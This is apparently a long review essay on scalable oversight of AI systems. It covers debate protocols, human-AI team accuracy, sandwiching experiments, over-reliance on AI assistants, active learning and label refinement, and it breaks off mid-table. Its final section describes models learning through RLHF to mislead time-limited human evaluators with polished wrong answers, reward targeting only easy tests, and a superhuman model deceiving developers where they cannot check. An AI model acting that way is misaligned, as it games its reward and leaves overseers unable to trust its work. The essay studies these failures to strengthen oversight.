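Bob wins the debate about primes because he can count them himself. In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater splits an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can tell which one is false. An honest opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong, and therefore that some part is wrong, but be unable to point to it, which leaves the judge with an unrefuted argument. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments emerged naturally in earlier experiments by Barnes (2020).

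An earlier remedy required debaters to write out the complete argument in a form people could judge. For code, they would have to document how and why every piece works, so debate would lose the brevity that made it attractive.

Prover-estimator debate instead changes who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say that Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins.

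Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the original rules, Bob would have to find the false step. Now he can give every step a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The judge then has no good reason to accept the conclusion, and Alice cannot name a step for which 99% is clearly unreasonable.

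The same tactic can defeat a correct argument. Even if all 100 steps were true, Bob could give each one 99% and lower the conclusion's probability to 37%. Alice could show that any one step deserved 100%, but that would correct Bob's estimate for that step by only one percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee victory to an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. A program with many overlapping tests might qualify, since no single test has to be decisive.

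The protocol's guarantee against a dishonest Alice does not depend on stability. An honest Bob wins on average with computational effort comparable to Alice's, even if Alice obfuscates. The protocol will therefore reject some sound arguments to keep out unsound ones, which seems the right priority for safety but could limit its usefulness if most useful arguments are unstable. The theory is also still being revised, and a version dated July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem that came from defining stability with conditional probabilities where marginal ones were needed.

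A human judge can also make a mistake on an easy check. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Both rates must be determined for each application, and the second requires experiments with people.

### Beating the human, beating the AI, or agreeing with it

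Suppose people answer 55% of a set of questions correctly, an AI system answers 75%, and people with the system's help answer 70%. The team does better than people alone, but copying the system's answers would have scored 75%, so the people's involvement lowered the accuracy. They would have added something only if the team had scored above 75%.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, human-AI combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, though the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. Teams tended to lose accuracy on decisions and gain on tasks that involved creating content. The combination usually beat both people and AI when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the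 AI alone when the AI was better. Overseers of a superhuman system would, by definition, be in the second situation.

CriticGPT, an AI critic for code review that McAleese and colleagues tested in 2024, fits this pattern. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report that it outperformed individual humans, but that the human-AI team did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also mention a trade-off between comprehensiveness and hallucination. A critic that reports more flaws also tends to report more that do not exist, and the overseer has to spend time dismissing the false ones.

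However, overall accuracy is an incomplete measure of oversight. A person who always agrees with an AI system that is right 95% of the time will score 95% and catch none of its mistakes. For safety, people's accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong matters more.

How well a judge can score by always agreeing with the AI depends on the baseline. Most debate experiments use consultancy as the baseline, in which a single AI system argues for an answer before the judge. Researchers usually assign it the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. In open consultancy, the system argues for the answer it prefers, so a judge who always agrees scores as well as the system does. This baseline is much harder to beat when the system is good. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had outperformed open consultancy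 with a modern frontier model as the consultant.

### Sandwiching, and a simple explanation for its success

The sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues passed the harder test. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant while answering multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions that often require specialized knowledge, and QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Reading such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five, so they depended on the assistant to find the relevant passages. The table gives accuracy in percent.

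| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Participants reported cross-examining the assistant by asking for individual facts before an answer, or by presenting each option as a separate true-or-false question and clearing the conversation in between. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations they could find in the story. Participants were still sometimes confident and wrong. At the highest possible confidence, the weighted vote was correct on 81% of the MMLU questions and 88% of the QuALITY questions.

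The experiment was small, with five people per task, and participants had an important advantage over real overseers because they learned the correct answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each task who had scored much higher than the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). They needed participants who knew less than the model, but they acknowledge that the exclusions made it harder to observe cases where assistance fails to help.

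Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that participants were significantly less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one turn with the model. They proposed that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which would make the MMLU result less impressive.

A hypothetical example shows how far that strategy could go. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 60, for a score of about 55%. A model scores 65%, and its accuracy doesn't depend on what the person knows. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the other 60, the team gets 40 + 39 = 79% right. This is close to the MMLU results, but the person hasn't evaluated any arguments. If the model improved to 95%, the same strategy would yield 97%, and the team's lead over the model would shrink from 14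 points to 2. The example doesn't prove that Bowman's participants behaved this way, and it doesn't explain their gains on QuALITY, where they could check quotations against the story. But it shows that a team can outscore both of its members without the skill needed to oversee a more knowledgeable system.

### Debate before human judges

The first human trials of debate found no benefit. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues that used questions from QuALITY, one with a single turn of debate and the other with two. Judges without full access to the information did not become more accurate in either study.

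Later experiments gave the debaters a source text that the judge could not see. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate outperformed consultancy in this setting. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of the judges' errors under consultancy to the consultant obscuring relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate has every reason to bring up. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judge, but used language models as debaters. Debate helped human judges substantially, and optimizing the debaters for persuasiveness made judgments more accurate. But in consultancy, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

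How far these successes generalize to superhuman AI depends on what the judge is missing. Hiding a text from the judge creates a real gap in information, but one that is unusually easy to close, because the judge can use a relevant quotation immediately. If the judge instead lacks the concepts needed to understand a proof, quoting any part of it may not help.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judges with a different handicap, which was that they already had opinions on the subject. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to assess factual claims about the disease. In the debate sessions, one copy of GPT-4o argued for a claim and another argued against it over three rounds. Both copies cited reference sources, and the judge could question either copy. In the consultancy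 sessions, a single copy argued for an assigned answer that was right half the time. Debate and consultancy each had 448 sessions.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy, which uses a single adviser, lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. Skeptics improved under both methods, and their 4.7-point advantage with debate was not statistically significant. The study therefore gives good evidence that debate is better than consultancy for people who start out near the scientific consensus, but only weak evidence for skeptics. When a judge was initially right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time.

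Carro and colleagues ran a larger trial with 507 people and stronger debaters. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the safety of mirror life, with no hidden text. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate, but did not change significantly among those who questioned a consultant (51.3% to 48.8%).

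Here the team beat the human alone but fell far short of the AI. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, answered 85% of the same kind of question correctly before reading any debate. A person who could trust that model would have done much better by copying its answers than by judging the debate. Debate could still be useful, because it is meant for situations in which nobody knows whether to trust the AI, but judgments that are 57.6% accurate on two-option questions would be a very noisy training signal.

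Combining judges reduced the noise somewhat. When groups voted after the debate, with each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, their accuracy was 65.3%, up from 45.8% before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate before voting added no further improvement. In a pooled sample of debate judges, keeping only judgments made with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but discarded nearly three quarters of the judgments. A developer could filter human labels by confidence, as researchers do with a small model's labels. Weaker language models that judged the debates had mixed results.

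### An AI helper that is usually right

Outside experiments, an overseer will often know which answer the AI prefers and that the AI is usually right. Recchia and colleagues created this situation in two trials, telling participants that the system was usually but not always right. The questions were about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language that few people know.

In the first trial, 192 people each answered four two-option questions before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. When asked directly in advance, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by adopting the model's original answers. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both options. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, although in an exploratory analysis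 it helped when the model's original answer was wrong.

Each participant was given one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 reached the right answer. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model switched to arguing for the correct answer. In another 40, participants drew contradictions out of the model, combined information from several lines of questioning, or both. Those 40 look like real oversight, but the method depends on the model contradicting itself when it is wrong. It would not work against a system with consistent false beliefs or one that was good at deception.

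The second trial gave people better conditions. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions over several weeks. They could spend about 20 minutes on each question and use the web, but no AI tools of their own. They saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, which were right 75% of the time. Half also received a form of decomposition, a list of questions to research written by GPT-4. For a Lojban translation of "I could do nothing but cry", for instance, the list included looking up the exact meanings of *klaku* and *krixa*, the only words that differed between the two options.

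People who had the lists of suggested questions scored 73% and people without them scored 74%, so the lists didn't help. Domain experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to guide a non-expert's research productively, so better lists might have worked. A comparison group of ten people saw no AI answer and also scored 73%. Two of them beat all 106 participants in the main trial, which shows that some people can do well on these questions with only a browser. The group was too small to show that the AI's answer held anyone back.

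Participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports one's existing beliefs. An explanation of a wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them may come to trust the conclusion. Paying participants $15 for each correct answer in the later part of the trial did not remove the effect.

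Decomposition may work better before the AI has produced any output for the overseer to believe. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used it to find out what a non-expert wants from a website. The system divides the project into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options at each one. Users can reply that they don't know or don't care. Earlier answers change the later questions, and at the end the system writes a requirements document. The researchers scored the document by the share of the user's actual requirements that it satisfied.

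With GPT-5, the score was 0.670, compared with 0.503 after an ordinary conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest relative gain, 54%, rising from 0.359 to 0.554. That figure overstates the benefit, because Gemini scored 0.464 when it wrote the document without consulting the user, and the gain over that score was 19%. A language model played the user in this main comparison, so the results support the claim that small decisions can carry enough information more strongly than the claim that real people would make those decisions well.

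### Showing evidence instead of verdicts

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Jain and colleagues, also mostly at Google DeepMind, tested which kinds of help have this effect. Their raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It also reported its confidence, measured as the share of its repeated attempts that reached the same verdict.

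On 1,918 sentences, the AI assistant alone was 87.7% accurate, individual raters without help were 75.1% accurate, and a majority vote among the raters was 80.6% accurate. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or less, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the human majority was right on 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the AI's verdict when it was confident and the human verdict when it wasn't. This raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct sentences than the AI alone. The combination beat the AI because people handled only the items they were better at, the condition Vaccaro and colleagues had found favorable.

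The researchers next tried to help people with those difficult sentences. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of the assistant's output, and a tenth group worked without assistance. The researchers defined over-reliance as doing worse than unassisted raters on sentences that the assistant got wrong.

- Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict, without the confidence score, were right on 86% of the sentences that the assistant got right, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. On sentences that it got wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. The two effects canceled out, leaving no significant overall gain.
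- Raters who saw only search results and selected quotations were right on 79.3% of the sentences that the assistant got right. On the others they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so there was no sign of over-reliance. Only this kind of help significantly improved overall accuracy on the difficult sentences.
- Raters who saw one argument for each verdict, a one-turn debate, did about as well as unassisted raters whether the assistant was right or wrong. They may have ignored the arguments.

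When a larger group of raters worked with the quotations, the combined system reached 91.3%. This was a statistically significant improvement over both people alone and AI alone, on a realistic task. The result supports the theory's basic idea that a weak judge benefits most from something they can check.

The advantage did not last into a later round, when the raters had more practice and their unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output with verdict and confidence now made raters significantly less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers would have to keep adapting the assistance as people's skills change. A measurement of how much AI help improves human judgment could go out of date within the same project, and so could any small model trained to imitate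 the assisted raters.

AI help also affects which labels are wrong. In the first trial by Recchia and colleagues, the questions the model originally got wrong were a quarter of the total but accounted for more than half of the participants' final mistakes. Some of those questions may have been harder for everyone, but people who rely on an assistant will still tend to repeat its errors. If the assistant is the student or a closely related model, many of the remaining label errors will be ones the student would have made anyway.

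Such errors could be especially hard for a student to overcome. A student can depart from a wrong label when it knows better than its supervisor, but here the mistake came from the student's own false belief. Labels from AI-assisted people might therefore contain fewer errors than a small model's labels but allow less weak-to-strong generalization. Neither Recchia and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues trained a student on the assisted verdicts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

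## Choosing what to check and learning from mistakes

A reviewer who finds a bug in an AI-written program will usually look for the same bug elsewhere, and may become stricter about code that had seemed safe. In the notation H(x, e, a, h), the history h affects both which item x the reviewer examines next and how they judge it. Researchers can use earlier labels to choose a frozen labeler's next item, but those labels can't change how it judges that item.

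### Finding a threshold with ten tests

Suppose workloads are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and a program handles every workload below some threshold θ and fails on every workload above it. A reviewer who wants to locate θ to within a thousandth could test 1,000 workloads picked at random. Neighboring tests would be about a thousandth apart on average, and θ would lie between the largest workload that passes and the smallest that fails, which gives roughly the required precision.

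A reviewer who chooses each test needs only about ten to locate θ, the point where the program starts to fail, to within about 1/1,000. The first test is at 0.5. If the program passes, θ must be higher, so the next test is at 0.75. If it fails there, θ lies between 0.5 and 0.75, and the next test is at 0.625. Each test halves the interval, so its length is 2⁻ᵏ after k tests and 1/1,024 after ten.

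This is the classic example of active learning, in which a learner chooses the items that someone else labels. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) states that reaching an acceptable error ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels if the items are random, or log(1/ε) if the learner chooses them. According to *Activized Learning* (2011), log₂(m) + 1 chosen labels can match m random ones, so 11 can match 1,000.

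The reduction in labels needed is usually much smaller on real tasks. In one of Settles's examples, a classifier learning to tell messages about baseball from messages about hockey reached 81% accuracy with 30 labels on messages it was unsure about, and 73% with 30 labels on random messages. Training on chosen items sometimes works less well than training on random ones, and a dataset built around one model's uncertainties may be less useful for training another. *Have LLMs Made Active Learning Obsolete?* (2025) still treats the approach as a preferred way to reduce the number of labels needed, provided that researchers solve three problems it identifies.

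A team with a budget for 500 careful human judgments has to choose what to check. There is little need for this in the standard weak-to-strong pipeline, because a small model can label half a dataset at almost no cost.

People can also volunteer a case that nobody asked about, which a static labeler w(x) cannot do. Suppose the program fails only in one narrow band of workloads, a thousandth of the scale wide. A pass at 0.5 doesn't reveal which side the band is on, so the reviewer may need about 1,000 evenly spaced tests to find it. An operator who remembers one crash can point to the band immediately, and the reviewer can then locate its edges by repeated halving. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) uses a similar problem to show that an overseer who can supply counterexamples may be exponentially more useful than one who only labels the items it is given.

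### The most informative items are often the hardest

In the workload example, a test is as reliable near θ as far from it, but human judgment is often less reliable near the boundary. People can recognize a clearly acceptable or clearly unacceptable answer, but they may be guessing about borderline ones, and most of the questions in active learning are about those.

Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, analyze a labeler whose accuracy falls toward 50% near the boundary. In one version of their model, a label at distance Δ from the boundary is correct with probability ½(1 + √Δ), which is 75% at a distance of 0.25 and 51.6% at 0.001. A learner can compensate by asking about the same item repeatedly and taking the majority answer. If each answer is correct with probability ½ + δ, the majority of about 1/δ² answers is right roughly 98% of the time.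 The learner therefore needs 16 answers at a distance of 0.25 and about 4,000 at 0.001.

Finding the threshold therefore takes thousands of questions instead of ten. The bounds in *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) follow the same pattern. The number of questions grows only logarithmically with the required precision if the labeler beats guessing by a fixed margin right up to the threshold, but polynomially if that margin shrinks to zero near it.

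For repetition to help, the mistakes must also be independent. A static labeler gives the same answer every time, a person may remember their previous answer and repeat it, and several people may share a misconception. Asking again doesn't correct any of these mistakes.

Letting the overseer decline to answer helps. Yan and colleagues show that if people say "I can't tell" more often as items get closer to the boundary, their abstentions can be used to locate it. Their algorithm compares the abstention rates at three points in the current interval and discards an outer quarter if people abstain significantly less there than in the middle. If accuracy above chance and willingness to answer both shrink with the square root of the distance to the boundary, using the abstentions reduces the number of questions needed to locate it within ε from the order of ε^(−3/2) to ε^(−1/2). For a precision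 of one part in a thousand, the number falls from about 32,000 to 32, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The method fails if the abstention rate is flat around the boundary, as it might be for an overseer who doesn't recognize hard cases. A small model's probabilities could serve the same purpose if they moved toward 0.5 near the boundary, so a static labeler can represent this ability.

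Baldridge and Palmer (2009), in *How well does active learning actually work?*, measured the tradeoff with two linguists, who labeled the grammatical parts of words in Uspanteko, a Mayan language, over 56 rounds. One was an expert on the language and the other had never worked on it. The expert's accuracy fell from 69.9% on random clauses to 61.2% when a classifier selected the clauses it was least sure about. The non-expert's fell from 74.4% to 60.0%.

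The classifier still learned more from the harder clauses. For the same annotation time, its error was about 6% lower than with random clauses, whichever linguist supplied the labels. This is encouraging for selective oversight, but with 69 possible labels, the annotators' 60% accuracy was far better than guessing and well above the point at which labels become almost worthless. Trust filtering favors easy items instead, which may be wiser when the overseer is close to guessing.

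### Letting the student propose the tests

A reader commenting on Ansh Radhakrishnan's post suggests a way to ask informative questions that a weak overseer can still answer. The student starts with several incompatible hypotheses about what the overseer wants. It then devises test cases that it predicts the overseer will find simple, but on which the hypotheses give different answers.

If a student is trained on human ratings in which confident answers are nearly always correct, it can't tell from the ratings whether people reward confidence or correctness. The student could propose an easy arithmetic question with two answers, one hesitant and right, the other confident and wrong. Almost any rater could judge the pair, and the verdict would favor one hypothesis over the other. In a similar example from the comment, the student predicts that a flattering response will win a comparison, identifies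 flattery as a way to induce mistakes, and stops using it.

For this to work, the student has to detect its own uncertainty. The commenter suggests comparing the predictions of several models, but hopes for a method that needs less compute. The student also has to predict what people will find simple. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which a neural network generated images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many were unrecognizable hybrids. A modern language model would probably write more sensible questions, but it could still misjudge which ones are easy.

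Even a perfect set of simple tests shows only what raters prefer when they can check the answer, as does a dataset filtered down to easy items. The student still has to generalize to cases where they can't. The proposal also relies on the student to choose revealing tests, and a deceptive student could avoid them. Researchers could use a frozen labeler to study the case where the student cooperates, since w accepts any item in the right format.

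### Practice, new rules and fresh feedback

People can improve quickly if they find out after each judgment whether they were right. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 native Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked them to pick the human one. Each participant judged 17 pairs, plus three attention checks. Participants were randomly assigned either to get feedback after every pair or to see their results only at the end.

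Participants who got immediate feedback became more accurate and better at judging how far to trust their own answers. Participants received no advice about what to look for, and many started with false beliefs about the style and readability of AI-written text. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. Practice alone may therefore produce an overseer who is experienced and confident but no more accurate.

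Recognizing AI-written text is different from judging whether an AI system's work is correct, and one session reveals little about months of oversight. A longer project by Jain and colleagues offers some evidence of learning, since its raters were more accurate without assistance in a later round, but it was not a controlled test of practice. The trial by Carro and colleagues could not detect learning because each person judged only one debate, a design chosen to prevent one debate from influencing judgments of the next. This makes the comparison of methods cleaner, but the result applies to novices, and someone who has judged 500 debates might do better or worse.

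What overseers learn also depends on which mistakes they discover. Bowman's participants saw every correct answer, but someone overseeing a superhuman system would learn from crashes, failed experiments, complaints and perhaps errors that colleagues had planted as a test, and would learn least about failures that stay hidden.

When overseers discover a pattern, they can revise their guidelines and correct old labels. Suppose a rater has approved 1,000 answers and then discovers that the AI system invents citations. The rater goes back to the 200 answers with citations and rejects 50 of them. A frozen labeler would have left all 50 labels wrong. Burns and colleagues warn that a student model could learn to imitate systematic errors that are easy to predict. An overseer who notices the pattern behind such errors can remove them together, but has to find scattered mistakes one by one.

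The old dataset may not contain examples of the next problem. After the correction, the system might stop inventing papers and start citing real ones that don't support its claims. To catch such changes, developers have long run RLHF in repeated rounds, in which people compare new answers from the current model. These people can change their standards between rounds, but the method doesn't require them to. A frozen small model can also judge each new batch, but it exposes new failures only if its fixed standards already cover them.

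### Refining the labels

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used both small models and hurried people as weak supervisors in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. They first fine-tuned a larger model on a weak supervisor's answers, and in the small-model experiments it became more accurate than those answers. They then tried to improve it with comparisons from the same kind of supervisor. The usual approach was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely.

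DPO gave little or no improvement when a small model supplied both the answers and the comparisons. If the researchers allowed large changes to the larger model, it adapted to mistakes in the comparisons. If they kept the changes small, it couldn't unlearn the errors it had picked up from the original answers.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the dataset.

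1. Split the questions and answers in half, and fine-tune one model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the questions in the other half, which it has not seen, so that it can't repeat memorized mistakes.
3. Ask the weak supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing one. Preferred new answers replace old ones, up to 15% of the dataset per round in the small-model experiments.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the revised dataset, and repeat.

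If exactly one of the two answers is right on each of 100 questions, and the old answer is right on 40 of them, accepting every new answer leaves the dataset with 60 correct answers. A supervisor who picks the right answer 65% of the time leaves it with 65. That gain is small, but in the experiments, performance got worse when Ye and colleagues replaced part of the dataset each round without any comparisons. They suggest that training on unselected model output may have caused the decline.

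Iterative label refinement beat DPO in all four small-model settings, which covered mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. For the human version, recruited workers wrote answers to 1,000 general instructions, spending one to two minutes on each. Workers also made 1,000 comparisons per method in each of two rounds, spending 30 to 60 seconds on each. One answer described a "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and a worker replaced it with a model's correct explanation.

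Refinement again outperformed DPO. In both rounds, workers preferred the model's answer with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of the questions, but less often in the second. Ye and colleagues suggest the decline may have occurred because the newer answers had become too complex to judge quickly, or because the model had not improved enough to produce consistently better ones.

The human results most resembled the simulations in which the original answers were unreliable but the comparisons were correct. Even with less than a minute per question, people seem to have compared answers on this task better than the small model would suggest. The instructions were within ordinary human ability, though, so the finding may not apply to work that people don't understand. The study also provides little evidence about how people learn, because the method improved the dataset without telling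 workers which of their choices were wrong.

### When experience makes judgment worse

Human annotators get tired, whereas a static small model's label for an item doesn't depend on how many items it has already labeled. Settles mentions fatigue as a source of variation in how long annotators take, and it may affect their accuracy too.

Complacency is harder to notice, because a reviewer who has stopped checking a good AI system will still usually be right. As the system improves and its failures become rarer, the reviewer gets fewer reminders to check.

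The Uspanteko study shows how a model's suggestions can complicate this. In some conditions, the linguists saw the labels the classifier rated most likely. When the non-expert labeled random clauses, seeing these suggestions reduced the classifier's error by about 6%. When the non-expert labeled the clauses with the least certain predictions, the suggestions increased the error by about 10%. Baldridge and Palmer note that an annotator who trusts the classifier can easily get these uncertain clauses wrong. But the non-expert's accuracy on them was almost the same with suggestions (60.3%) as without (60.0%). Perhaps the suggestions changed which labels were wrong and made the mistakes more like the classifier's own. Differences in working speed could also have contributed, because the researchers compared results for equal annotation time. The study included only one non-expert, so it can't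 settle the question.

Over many rounds, an overseer's standards could also drift toward the model's habits. A toy calculation shows what might happen. Let m be the number of unsupported claims per page that an AI system writes, and s the number that its overseer tolerates. In each round, training moves m 40% of the way toward s, while familiarity moves s 10% of the way toward m:

new m = m + 0.4(s − m)

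new s = s + 0.1(m − s)

If s starts at 0 and m at 10, both converge on 2. The overseer and the system then fully agree, but the overseer accepts two unsupported claims per page that they would have rejected at the start. With a static labeler, s would stay at 0 and m would approach 0. The 10% is invented, and the real rate might be negligible, but any drift of this kind would make a static labeler an optimistic proxy for a human overseer.

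Developers can look for drift by repeating old items without telling the reviewer, but a changed verdict is not necessarily a worse one. The Uspanteko expert scored lower than the non-expert in most conditions, partly because she worked about twice as fast and partly because she had revised her analysis of the language since the answer key was made. She gave nearly 9% of the word parts a new label for Spanish loans and insertions, compared with 1% for the non-expert, and the scoring counted every use as an error. On clauses that each linguist happened to label twice, she was consistent 88% of the time and the non-expert 82%. Scoring against a fixed answer key can therefore count learning as error. Without a trusted key, developers can use repeated items to tell that a reviewer's standards have changed, but not whether they have improved.

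### Replacing the teacher

The closest counterpart to a learning overseer in static experiments is a chain of models. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student in their chess experiments. The chain raised PGR, especially for the largest students. In preliminary tests, it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

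Whether several small steps work better than one large step can depend on the task, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the first supervisor scores 50%, and the next three models have ceilings of 60%, 70% and 80%. On a task like chess, one large step might recover 10% of the gap, while each small step recovers 40%. Training the largest model directly would give 53%, while training the three models in turn would give 54%, 60.4% and finally 68.2%. On a task like the language datasets, where larger gaps often had higher PGR, one large step might recover 50% and each small step 30%. Direct training would give 65% and the chain 64.7%. In reward modeling, PGR was low even for small gaps, so each step in a chain gained little.

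Uzunoğlu and colleagues found a smaller benefit from an ordinary chain on chess puzzles. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 39.1% at the end of the chain and 38.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model. Trust filtering at each step evidently helped the gains accumulate, since the chain then reached 48.2%, compared with 44.1% for direct training with the filter.

A chain of models can imitate an overseer whose accuracy rises over time, but it improves for a different reason. Each new teacher is a larger model that starts with more knowledge from pretraining, whereas a person who learns on the job keeps the same general ability and gains new evidence, such as a complaint about a false citation. An ordinary chain receives no such evidence. If the first model wrongly favors answers with citations, a later model may overcome the error or pass it on, but nobody goes back to correct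 the first model. Information about what the original supervisor wants enters the chain only through the first set of labels.

Researchers could imitate a human overseer's learning more closely by keeping the supervisor the same size and retraining it between rounds on a few of its exposed mistakes. In the citation example, they would show the small model some of the 50 rejected answers, have it relabel the old data and judge a fresh batch from the student, and then train the student again. To be realistic, the corrections would have to cover only mistakes that a human overseer could plausibly have discovered.

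## Overseers who can be deceived or persuaded

A static labeler's mistakes are fixed before the student's training starts, but an overseer who reads the student's work can be misled by it. If a better-written argument persuades the overseer to approve a wrong answer, the label changes even though the answer is still wrong.

### Rising approval and flat accuracy

Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly. An evaluator accepts 90% of the correct answers but only 20% of the wrong ones, which are plainly written and contain mistakes that are easy to see. The approval rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%. After more training, the model's wrong answers are polished, and the evaluator accepts 85% of them. Accuracy is still 50%, but the approval rate rises to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 85% = 87.5%.

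A developer who tracked only approval would think the model had improved greatly. With plain errors, the model would have needed to answer about 96% of the questions correctly to reach 87.5% approval. The accuracy of the evaluator's verdicts has fallen from 85% to 52.5%, barely better than chance.

Polish also removes most of the incentive to be right. If p is the model's accuracy, t the share of correct answers the evaluator accepts, and f the share of wrong answers the evaluator accepts, then

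approval = p × t + (1 − p) × f

If an evaluator approves a fraction t of correct answers and a fraction f of incorrect ones, each extra percentage point of accuracy raises approval by t − f points. The increase is 0.7 points when the errors are obvious and 0.05 when they are polished. If the evaluator found correct answers unfamiliar and accepted only 60% of them, t − f would be negative for polished errors, and training on approval would push the model toward incorrect answers.

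### Selection and intent

Selection alone could explain this example, because training makes approved outputs more common regardless of why the evaluator approved them. For the deception to be intentional, the model would have to give an answer it represents as false because it predicts that the evaluator will believe it.

This example covers only questions the model cannot answer, and assumes that 5% of its wrong answers happen to be polished at first. If each round of training reweights the two styles in proportion to their approval rates, the ratio of polished to plain answers grows by a factor of 0.85/0.20 = 4.25 every round. Over four rounds, the polished share rises from 5% to 18%, 49%, 80% and then 94%. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but rewarding approval still favors polished wrong answers, even if the model does not detect that they are wrong.

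A model that deceives intentionally could do so only where people can't check it. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike worries that a superhuman model would probably understand when its developers were relying on generalization they couldn't verify, and that this would be a natural time for it to act against them. He suggests applying so many consistency checks, such as asking the same question in different ways, that lying consistently would take more ability than the model has. Such checks are less useful against selection, because a model that has merely acquired a convincing style may give the same wrong answer every time.

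### Feedback training and time-limited evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this kind of selection with human evaluators. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning. One answered questions about QuALITY stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs for APPS, a set of programming problems.

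Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after this training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model produced them. For the stories, 35 freelancers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per question and could write and run their own tests. The correct answers came from untimed annotators and from an average of 34 tests per program.

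The rewards came from automatic substitutes for the evaluators. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments about the stories. Another was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. For programs, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The table shows the results in percent, with changes in percentage points.

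| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
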